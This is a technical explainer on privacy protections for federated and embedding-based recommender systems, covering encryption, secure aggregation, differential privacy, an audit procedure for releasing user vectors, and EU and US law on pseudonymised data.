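*Federated User Behavior Modeling for Privacy-Preserving LLM Recommendation* (2026) also uploads vectors computed from product text, but adds noise and replaces each item's vector with that of a similar item. It argues that an attacker can identify the original item with probability at most $1/k$, where $k$ is the average number of neighbours. This bound holds only if the neighbours are equally likely, and a neighbour can still reveal what kind of product the original was.

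### Ways to protect updates

The main protections differ in what the server can see and who could undo them:

| Protection | What the server sees | Who could undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Decoy items | Real and decoy updates mixed together | The server alone, by comparing rounds |
| Encryption with a key that users share | Encrypted numbers, and the rated items if devices send only those rows | The server with one user's help |
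| Masks that cancel out | The sum, if devices mask every row | The server with enough users' help |
| Two servers | The sum | The two operators together |
| Fragments exchanged between users | Mixtures of several users' fragments | The server with the users who received the fragments |
| Noise on the device | Noisy reports | Nobody, within the limit set by epsilon |

### Decoy items

In an early method called FedRec, each device also sends updates for random items that its owner hasn't rated. *A Scenario-Oriented Survey of Federated Recommender Systems* (2025) notes that these decoys add noise to the item table and can make recommendations worse. According to *Spattack* (2025), a later version, FedRec++, uses some of the devices to remove this noise.

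If the decoys change every round, the server can filter them out, as with repeated noisy releases of a purchase history. For example, if a user has rated 50 of 10,000 films and the device adds a new set of 150 random decoys each round, all 50 real films appear in both of the first two rounds, but only about two decoys do. Keeping the same decoys prevents this comparison, but the server can still look for groups of related films, since random decoys rarely fit a person's tastes. The 150 decoys also make the upload four times as large.

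### Encrypting the updates

Homomorphic encryption lets a server add encrypted numbers without decrypting them. In Chai and colleagues' design, the users share a secret key that the server doesn't have. They encrypt their updates, and the server applies these to an encrypted item table that only the users can read. Accuracy is the same as without encryption.

Training time depends on whether the devices hide which films their owners have rated. In a 2019 test with 610 users and 2,560 films, a training round took 335 seconds when devices sent updates only for rated films. This hid the ratings but not which films the users had rated. When devices hid that too, by sending an encrypted zero for every unrated film, a round took 5,786 seconds, or about 96 minutes. The server's calculations took about 95 percent of the time, so faster servers would help. However, the prototype used 1,024-bit keys,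 and the longer keys now standard would make it slower.

Another weakness is that the users share a key, so any one of them could expose everyone's updates by giving it to the server. Chai and colleagues left such collusion to future work.

### Masks that cancel out

*Secure aggregation* lets the server learn the sum of the updates without seeing any individual update. In the version Yang and colleagues describe, each pair of users agrees on a random number, which one user adds to their update and the other subtracts from theirs. Suppose two users have updates of 0.3 and −0.1 and agree on 5.2. They send 5.5 and −5.3, which still add up to 0.2. Real systems use arithmetic that wraps around at a large number, so a masked update looks completely random.

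Masking only the rated items would still reveal which items they are. Masking every row for a large catalogue would require each device to send a lot of data, about 2.5 gigabytes per round for Yahoo's prod2vec table.

Yang and colleagues try to reduce the overhead with a *personalized mask*. Each device trains a private model to predict its owner's ratings, subtracts the predictions from the actual ratings, and uses only the differences in federated training. If the private model is accurate, the differences reveal little about the ratings, and the device can send its updates without secure aggregation. But devices send updates only for rated items, so the updates still reveal to the server which items each user rated.

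### Two servers and short keys

*SecEmb* (Mai, Ding and colleagues, 2025) hides both the items and the updates without making every device process the whole catalogue. It uses two servers whose operators must not share what they receive.

To download one item vector, the device writes a list with a 1 for the item it wants and a 0 for every other item. It splits this list into two random-looking lists that add up to the original. Using the five-product example from the first section, a device that wants the vector for nappies might send:

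| Product | Original list | To the first server | To the second server |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prenatal vitamins | 0 | 7 | −7 |
| Nappies | 1 | −3 | 4 |
| Running shoes | 0 | 2 | −2 |
| Energy gels | 0 | 5 | −5 |
| Paperback novel | 0 | −1 | 1 |

Each server multiplies every item vector by the number next to it and adds up the results. The first server returns (5.0, 6.3, 0.7) and the second (−4.2, −6.3, −0.2). The device adds the two and gets (0.8, 0.0, 0.5), the vector for nappies. Neither server can tell which vector the device wanted.

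Sending a number for every product would be slow, so SecEmb uses function secret sharing to compress each list into a short key. Uploads work similarly, with the numbers of the update replacing the 1. Each server adds up its shares from all devices, and combining the two totals gives the sum of the updates. Devices can hide how many items they rated by padding or cutting their requests to a fixed number.

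SecEmb is efficient because most users rate few items. In one MovieLens dataset of 27,278 films, almost 90 percent of users had rated 300 or fewer. Compared with the most efficient form of ordinary secure aggregation, SecEmb reduced communication by a factor of up to 90 and computation on the device by a factor of up to 70, with no loss of accuracy. Each server still has to process the whole item table for every request.

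### When the sum reveals one person

Even a correctly computed sum can reveal which films a person rated. If only one participant has rated a film, that film's row in the sum is that person's update. If the same person is also the only one to have rated a second film, one row is a multiple of the other, like (0.3, 0.4) and (−0.15, −0.2). With 300 numbers per row, this would almost never happen by chance, so the server can conclude that one person rated both films. Anyone who knows who rated the first film then also knows that this person rated the second.

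The devices need to add noise even if each round has a minimum number of participants, because only a few of those participants may have rated a given film.

### Exchanging fragments between users

Users can mix their updates with fewer resources by exchanging parts of them. In *Federated Hash Projected Latent Factor Learning* (He, 2026), each device first reduces every number in its update to its sign, +1 or −1. It then splits this reduced update into fragments that add up to it, keeps one and sends the others to randomly chosen users. Each device uploads the sum of the fragment it kept and those it received, so the total across all devices stays the same.

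Using signs instead of ordinary numbers reduced communication by a factor of 16 to 17. The evidence for exchanging fragments is much weaker. On Amazon data, an attack that tried to reconstruct ratings had an average error of 1.495 without the exchange and 1.502 with it. On data from the review site Epinions, the error rose from 1.538 to 1.540. The exchange therefore barely affected this attack. Its main purpose is to hide which items people have rated, and the test did not measure whether it did so.

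The fragments can also leak information to the users who receive them. Fragments made only of +1 and −1 can't cover both rated and unrated items, because an odd number of them never adds up to 0 and an even number never adds up to +1 or −1. If the fragments cover only the rated items, every recipient learns which items the sender has rated.

### Noise on the device

Local differential privacy protects users even if the server and all other users work together. Minto, Haller and colleagues (2021), in *Stronger Privacy for Federated Collaborative Filtering With Implicit Feedback*, developed a version at Brave, which makes a web browser. In each round, the device picks one number at random from the whole table of item updates and limits it to a value $g$ between −1 and 1. It then reports only a plus or a minus, using a form of randomized response:

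$$\Pr[\text{plus}] = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{g}{2} \cdot \frac{e^{\varepsilon} - 1}{e^{\varepsilon} + 1}$$

At $\varepsilon = 1$, the probability of a plus is 0.62 for $g = 0.5$ and 0.5 for $g = 0$. The probability always stays between 0.27 and 0.73, as differential privacy at this epsilon requires. The choice of item doesn't depend on the user's history, so it reveals nothing about that history.

For the average to be right, the server has to count each report as plus or minus

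$$B = \frac{e^{\varepsilon} + 1}{e^{\varepsilon} - 1} \cdot MF$$

where $M$ is the number of items and $F$ is the length of each vector. With 5,000 films, ten numbers per film and $\varepsilon = 1$, $B$ is about 108,000, although no real value exceeds 1. The model learned very slowly from one report per device, so Minto and colleagues had each device send $k$ reports per round. Over $T$ rounds, the total epsilon can reach $Tk\varepsilon$.

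The reports also pass through a proxy that removes IP addresses and shuffles reports from different users. This makes it harder for the server to link reports from the same person, but the higher total still applies if the proxy's operator helps the server.

With 50,000 users and 5,000 films, the system placed a held-out film in a user's top ten up to 68 percent of the time. With all 75,040 users and 9,781 films, the rate still exceeded 50 percent. A smaller service would have fewer reports to average out the noise. Gao and colleagues warn that noise could make a model useless when people have rated few of the items.

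Combining noise with secure aggregation lets each device add less noise. If the server sees only the sum from 1,000 devices, each device can add about one thirty-second of the noise that the sum needs, because the standard deviation of summed independent noise grows with the square root of the number of devices. The privacy guarantee then requires most of the devices to add their share.

*Beyond Centralization* (Slokom and Bellogin, 2026) used both for 53 days in a live film recommender with 22 participants and 8,807 titles, with $\varepsilon = 2$. Participants clicked on 65 percent of the standard recommendations, but the study did not compare shared training with training on each device alone, so it is unclear whether the noisy updates helped. The paper also doesn't state whether $\varepsilon$ covers one update or all 53 days.

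### Leaks when a server looks up items

Protecting the training updates doesn't protect a customer whose purchase history later goes to a server for recommendations. The server uses each item's number to find its row in the embedding table. Encryption or secure hardware can hide the values in the calculation, but someone who can watch the server's memory may still see which rows it reads.

In *Data Leakage via Access Patterns of Sparse Features* (2022), Hashemi, Xiong and colleagues used data from the Chinese shopping site Taobao to study what such an observer could learn. A person's two latest purchases were unique at that moment in 98 percent of 200,000 samples. The observer could therefore track a customer by treating requests with the same two latest purchases as coming from one person. Even when the requests were up to 11 days apart, about 98 percent of these matches were correct.

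Purchases also revealed traits. For 41 percent of the brands, all customers were of the same gender. This figure probably exaggerates the risk, because it includes every brand with only one customer.

Many companies hash item numbers to keep their tables small, so several items share a row, but this hides little. Shrinking the brand table to a tenth of its size reduced the information in each lookup only from 9.9 to 9.3 bits. An observer who knew the type of hash function and how popular the items were could work out the secret key. The observer's first guess at the original item was then right for about 62 percent of lookups, and one of the top ten guesses was right for about 94 percent.

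A completely secret, random assignment of items to rows is harder to break, but it still preserves which purchases tend to occur together. If $X$ is the table of how often people buy each pair of items one after the other, and $B$ records which item goes to which row, the observer sees

$$Y = B X B^{\top}$$

An observer who knows $X$ from other data can search for the $B$ that fits best. For product categories, matching popularity alone identified 23 percent of lookups when the table had a tenth as many rows as there were categories. Matching pairs of purchases identified up to 94 percent when the table had 80 percent as many rows as categories.

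These attacks require an observer inside the cloud service who has unusually detailed access. Hashemi and colleagues acknowledge that most of the attacks would fail if the cloud provider reliably prevented others from watching its memory.

### Hiding the lookups

*Oblivious RAM* hides which row a server needs by also reading and writing many random rows. According to Hashemi and colleagues, even the most optimized version makes memory operations 8 to 10 times slower, which they consider too slow for live recommendations.

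SecEmb's two-server download is another solution. Each server reads the whole table for every request, so its memory accesses don't depend on which item the device wants. Mai and colleagues designed the method for training, so a live service would have to check whether it was fast enough.

A company can also let each device look up vectors in its own copy of the item table, as in the design of Curmei and colleagues. A table of 10,000 films with 64 numbers each takes up only about 2.6 megabytes. Yahoo's would take up 2.5 gigabytes, so a large shop might send only the vectors of its popular products. If devices then requested the missing vectors one at a time, the server would learn about users' rarest purchases, which are the most useful for identifying them.

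## Auditing a protected system and deciding whether to release it

Most protections block one kind of leak and leave others open, so a company should test its whole system before it shares anything. Suppose a shop has a million customers and 100,000 products, and every Monday it wants to send an advertising partner a user vector for each customer. Each vector has 300 numbers and is the average of the embeddings of all the items that customer has bought. It comes with a hashed e-mail address so that the partner can find the customer online.

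### 1. Write down the threat model

| Question | Answer for this shop |
|---|---|
| Who could see the vectors? | The partner, companies it passes them to, and anyone who breaks into its systems |
| What do they already have? | The item table, earlier weeks' vectors, and some customers' purchases and traits |
| What might they want to learn? | Items, identity, traits, and membership in the training data |

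The shop should assume that the partner has the item table, even if the shop has never shared it, because one leaked copy exposes every vector. The partner may also receive data from other shops. Vlachogiannakis and colleagues found that visiting as few as five online shops could expose a customer's entire profile to third parties.

The shop should also decide now how much leakage it would accept. If it waits for the results, it will be tempted to choose limits that the system already meets.

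### 2. Attack the unprotected vectors

These first attacks provide a baseline. If an attack fails on unprotected vectors, its failure on protected ones doesn't show that the protection works.

- **Items:** Decode the vectors with the screening method, using real purchase histories of different sizes, and record how many the attack recovers completely.
- **Identity:** Give the attacker a few purchases by each test customer and see how often the right vector ranks first. Then remove the e-mail hashes and try to link each vector to the same customer's vector from the week before.
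- **Traits:** Train several kinds of classifier on the vectors, and on the raw purchase lists for comparison.
- **Membership:** Train some recommenders with a chosen customer or purchase and some without, then test whether an attacker can tell them apart.

The item test has to include the changes in a customer's average from week to week. In the five-product example from the first section, the customer with the vitamins, nappies and running shoes has an average of (0.60, 0.33, 0.27). If she then buys energy gels, her average becomes (0.50, 0.45, 0.275). The partner multiplies the new average by four, subtracts three times the old one, and gets (0.2, 0.8, 0.3), which is the vector for the gels. If the partner doesn't know the number of products, it can find it by trial and error.

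The identity test often succeeds because a customer who bought nothing last week has exactly the same vector as before. Giving everyone a new identifier each week therefore wouldn't stop the partner from tracking that customer.

In the trait test, all of a customer's weekly vectors must go into the same group, either training or test. Otherwise the classifier can score well by recognizing customers from the training group, even if it has learned nothing general about the trait.

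The membership test matters mainly if the shop also releases its item table or recommendations, because the partner already knows that everyone with a vector is a customer. A shop that trains on friendships between its users also has to test whether those friendships leak, since He and colleagues describe attacks that infer whether a particular friendship was in the training data.

### 3. Choose a protection for each secret

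| Secret | Protections that address it | Protections that don't |
|---|---|---|
| Items | Leaving sensitive products out before averaging; noisy set encodings, which hide single items; user-level noise, which hides whole histories | Averaging; rounding to 8 bits; keeping the item table secret, which fails after one leak; training the item table privately |
| Identity | Removing identifiers and also adding user-level noise | Hashing e-mail addresses; large groups, as in FLoC, where four weeks of group numbers were almost always unique; item-level noise, which leaves about 95 of 100 known purchases to match at an epsilon of 3 |
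| Traits | RAID, LEGO and FedAU2, which often brought gender close to guessing but cover only chosen traits; user-level noise, which covers all traits | Leaving the trait out of the training data; using shorter vectors; deleting the most telling products, which leaves many weak clues |
| Membership | Training with user-level differential privacy at an epsilon of about 1 or less | Popularity randomization, which left an AUC of up to 0.81; secure aggregation, which hides updates but not what the finished table reveals; noise on the user vectors alone |

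Protections from different rows may not all work when combined. For example, removing gender from the vectors may change how much noise the shop needs to add. The shop therefore has to test the vectors exactly as the partner would receive them.

### 4. Attack again with full knowledge of the protection

The attacker in this test should know the code and all the settings, but not the random numbers drawn or any secret keys. The shop runs the protection on customers whose purchases and traits the attacker knows, trains new attacks on the protected vectors, and tries those attacks on everyone else.

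Two common mistakes are reusing the attacks from the baseline and testing with only the classifier that the protection was trained against. Adversarial training has sometimes made it easier for a newly trained attacker to infer gender. Some classifiers miss leaks that others find, so the audit should include several kinds and report the most successful attack.

Some protections depend on keeping more than a key secret. PGPO, for example, replaces descriptive phrases. Even in their white-box test of it, Lin and colleagues did not give the attacker the order in which the model processed the phrases, the replacements it stored along the way, or the record of which replacement belonged to which phrase. Anyone with that record could look up the originals. An audit should list every such secret and estimate the damage if it leaked.

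### 5. Look for the people an average hides

Suppose that an attack recognizes 1 percent of the members of the training data with certainty and guesses at random for everyone else. Its AUC is

$$0.01 \times 1 + 0.99 \times 0.5 = 0.505$$

which looks like guessing. But if all million customers are in the training data, the attack has exposed 10,000 people.

The leak becomes visible at a low false-alarm rate. When the threshold wrongly flags 0.1 percent of non-members, the attack catches 1.1 percent of members, 11 times as many as guessing would. If half of the people tested are members, about 92 percent of those it flags are members. He and colleagues therefore emphasize how attacks perform when few false alarms are allowed.

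Measuring this takes a large test group, and finding no fully exposed customers in a small one is weak evidence. If an attack exposes nobody among $n$ randomly chosen customers, the true share could still, with 95 percent confidence, be as high as about

$$\frac{3}{n}$$

For 300 customers that is 1 percent, or 10,000 people in the whole shop. For 30,000 customers it is 0.01 percent, or 100 people.

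Random samples contain few of the people most at risk, so the shop should also report results separately for customers with rare purchases and for those with very short histories. It can also add invented customers with unusual baskets to its data and run the attacks on them.

### 6. Measure what the protection costs

The shop should compare how well the partner can choose adverts with the protected vectors, with the original vectors, and with no vectors. If the protected vectors are hardly better than none, there is no reason to send them. The comparison should cover customers with unusual tastes as well as the average across all customers, because noise often harms recommendations most for those with unusual tastes.

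Comparing two protections is fair only if both are set to the same strength. Suppose one lowers the AUC for gender to 0.60 and reduces advert clicks by 2 percent, while another lowers it to 0.55 and reduces clicks by 8 percent. Neither is clearly better, so the shop should adjust the settings until both give the same AUC, then compare the clicks.

Lin and colleagues compared methods after making each one move the embeddings equally far. This is fairer than comparing default settings, but methods that move the vectors equally far can still protect them very differently. For example, adding the same large number to every entry of every vector moves them all a long way but hides nothing from an attacker who knows about it.

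The test data also have to resemble the shop's own. Many of the tests of trait removal used MovieLens-1M, whose ratings date from around 2000. In Lin and colleagues' version, 6,038 people had rated an average of 56 films each, from a list of 3,629. Their Amazon book data averaged only 17 books per person, from a list of 5,658. The invented shop sells 100,000 products, and customers buy some of them repeatedly. Film ratings also include nothing like a pregnancy test or insulin needles. Results from such data can help the shop choose which protections to try, but the decision to release should depend on tests with its own purchase records.

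### 7. Count the releases

A protection that works for one Monday's release may fail over a year, because the partner can keep every vector and average out the noise. If the noise is independent each week, averaging 52 vectors of a customer who has bought nothing new makes the noise about seven times smaller.

The shop can work backwards from a total. Suppose it wants user-level privacy with $\varepsilon = 3$ and $\delta = 10^{-7}$ for each customer over a year. If every item vector has length 1 or less, so does every average, and two customers' averages can differ by at most 2. For normally distributed noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ in each entry, the privacy spent on $T$ releases follows from

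$$\rho^2 = \frac{2^2\, T}{2\sigma^2}$$

Converting $\rho$ to epsilon as in private alternating least squares gives the following limits:

| Releases per year | Epsilon for each release | Typical length of the noise |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 | 68 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 137 |
| 12 | 0.84 | 237 |
| 52 | 0.40 | 494 |

The vector has a length of at most 1. Even if the shop released vectors only once a year, the noise would be at least 68 times as long as the vector, so the partner could learn almost nothing useful about an individual customer. The shop therefore can't send these vectors every week and also promise meaningful protection for whole purchase histories. It could accept a weaker, item-level guarantee, but the partner could then infer habits and traits from the history as a whole.

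### 8. Decide what to release

The partner may not need a vector. If it only wants to choose between 20 kinds of advert, the shop can work out the best category for each customer and send that instead, using a version of randomized response. It reports the true category with probability

$$\frac{e^{\varepsilon}}{e^{\varepsilon} + 19}$$

and otherwise picks one of the other 19 at random. At $\varepsilon = 3$, the report is correct 51 percent of the time, compared with 5 percent for guessing. The guarantee covers the customer's whole history, because changing every purchase can change only which category is the true one.

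The shop can store each answer and send the same one every week without further privacy loss. If it recomputes the categories once a year, each new answer adds another 3 to the total epsilon. It should also leave out categories such as baby products. If one customer in 20 belonged in that category, about half of the customers reported in it would really belong there.

The shop could instead keep the vectors in-house. The partner would send its adverts to the shop, which would choose one for each customer. The partner would never receive vectors that it could later decode into customers' histories, but it could still learn something from who clicks, so this design needs its own audit.

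Whichever option it chooses, the shop should repeat the audit when it retrains its item table, changes partners or learns of a better attack. It can stop future releases but can't take back vectors that the partner has already copied.

### When EU law treats vectors as personal data

If the vectors are personal data, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, applies to the release. The most relevant court case concerns written comments rather than embeddings. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), an EU agency that deals with failing banks, collected comments from the former shareholders and creditors of a Spanish bank. It *pseudonymised* some of them, replacing each name with a code that only the SRB could link to a person, and passed them to the consultancy Deloitte.

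On 4 September 2025, the Court of Justice of the EU, in *European Data Protection Supervisor v Single Resolution Board* (2025), ruled that pseudonymised data are not personal data for everyone in all cases:

- For the organization that can link the codes to people, the data remain personal.
- For the recipient, they may not be personal if it can't undo the coding or identify people by other means, such as comparing the data with other records.
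- If the recipient passes them to someone who has reasonable means to identify people, they are personal data for that transfer and for what the new recipient does with them.

In *Case C-413/23 P* (2025), the Court of Justice of the EU set aside a lower court's judgment and sent the case back without settling whether Deloitte could identify anyone. The case concerned a regulation for EU institutions, but courts should interpret the matching parts of that regulation and the GDPR in the same way.

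The invented shop keeps its customers' names and purchases, so the vectors are personal data for the shop. It has to tell customers about the partner when it collects their data. According to the EU Court of Justice's press release *The Court of Justice clarifies the scope of the concept* (2025), the SRB had the same duty whether or not the comments were personal data for Deloitte.

The vectors will usually be personal data for the partner as well, because the partner uses the hashed e-mail addresses to find customers online. Adding noise doesn't change this, because a randomly altered category with an e-mail hash attached is still a record about an identifiable person, even though it reveals little about them.

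Without the hashes, the answer depends partly on the results of the audit. The Court considers the risk of identification insignificant if identifying someone is illegal or would take disproportionate time, money and work. A shop would struggle to argue that the effort is disproportionate if its own test matched vectors to customers within minutes on an ordinary computer. A contract that forbids re-identification may help, but the judgment refers to prohibition by law, so the shop shouldn't rely on the contract alone.

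### Item tables and other trained models

A shop that trains an item table on purchases has to consider the buyers, even though the table describes products. In a December 2024 opinion, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, said it considers an AI model anonymous only if it is very unlikely that anyone could identify the people whose data went into it or extract their personal data through queries. *EDPB Publishes Opinion on Processing of Personal Data*, a summary by the law firm Hunton, adds that this likelihood has to be insignificant, considering all the means that the company or anyone else is reasonably likely to use.

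The EDPB opinion does not prescribe a method for showing that a model is anonymous, and regulators assess each model separately. Membership tests and private training are therefore useful evidence, but no fixed epsilon makes an item table legally anonymous. The EDPB also warns that using a model trained on unlawfully processed data may itself be unlawful, unless the company has properly anonymised the model.

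In July 2026 the EDPB adopted draft guidelines on anonymisation to replace those from 2014. Sidley's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026) explains that the draft follows the Court's approach, so the same dataset can be personal for one organization and anonymous for another. PPC Land's *EDPB replaces 2014 anonymity test with 3 part framework for ad data* (2026) reports that the draft also addresses re-identification by inference, which is particularly relevant to embeddings. The public consultation ran until 30 October 2026, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026).

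### Proposals to change the definition

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed a narrower definition of personal data as part of its Digital Omnibus package. Under the proposal, data would not necessarily have counted as personal even if it could be used to identify someone, according to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. IAPP's *EU member states' leaked Digital Omnibus compromise proposal eliminates revised GDPR definition* reports that the EU's data protection authorities objected. They argued that a definition should state what personal data is rather than what it isn't, and that the Commission shouldn't decide when pseudonymised data stops being personal.

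The member states agreed their position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). White reports that they want to keep the current definition and add rules on pseudonymisation. An earlier Council of the EU paper suggested that the EDPB should specify when pseudonymisation effectively prevents others from identifying people. Such criteria could give companies a clearer standard for audits like this one.

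Tar (2026) reported in *EU lawmakers' first draft sets stage for changes to Digital Omnibus package* that the European Parliament had received a first draft report in July. Parliament had not agreed its position by late October, and final negotiations can't begin until it does. On 17 November, the German news page *Digitaler Omnibus* still described the changes to the GDPR as planned. A company releasing vectors in late 2026 should therefore work with the existing definition.

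### Hashed identifiers in the United States

Staff at the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, published a post titled *No, hashing still doesn't make your data anonymous* in July 2024. They argued that a hash can be used to identify and track a person even if it looks meaningless, and that companies shouldn't claim otherwise. The post is guidance about hashed identifiers and doesn't discuss embeddings. But a user vector that stays the same from week to week can be used to track a person in the same way, so calling it anonymous carries a similar risk.

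Vlachogiannakis and colleagues point out that the partner can also match a hash to a customer later, even if it finds no match at first. If someone opens a Facebook account with an e-mail address that shops have already sent in hashed form, Facebook can attach the earlier shopping data to the new profile.

### Where lawyers disagree

Lawyers draw different conclusions from the SRB judgment. In *IT and data*, the law firm Osborne Clarke emphasizes the opportunities for business. It expects that recipients who can't reasonably re-identify anyone will generally be able to treat pseudonymised data as non-personal, and to analyse and combine it more freely. But a recipient of embeddings may need its own audit to determine whether it can reasonably re-identify people, because combining datasets can provide the means to do so.

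Garrigues, a Spanish law firm, is more concerned with people's rights. A customer may want to see or delete the vector a partner holds about them, but a partner that really can't identify anyone can't find it. Garrigues asks what rights the customer then has against the partner, and what information the partner would have to provide.

Governments also disagree about whether to change the definition. In comments that the Council of the EU (2026) published in March, Austria welcomed keeping the current definition, while Sweden wanted to continue discussing an updated one.
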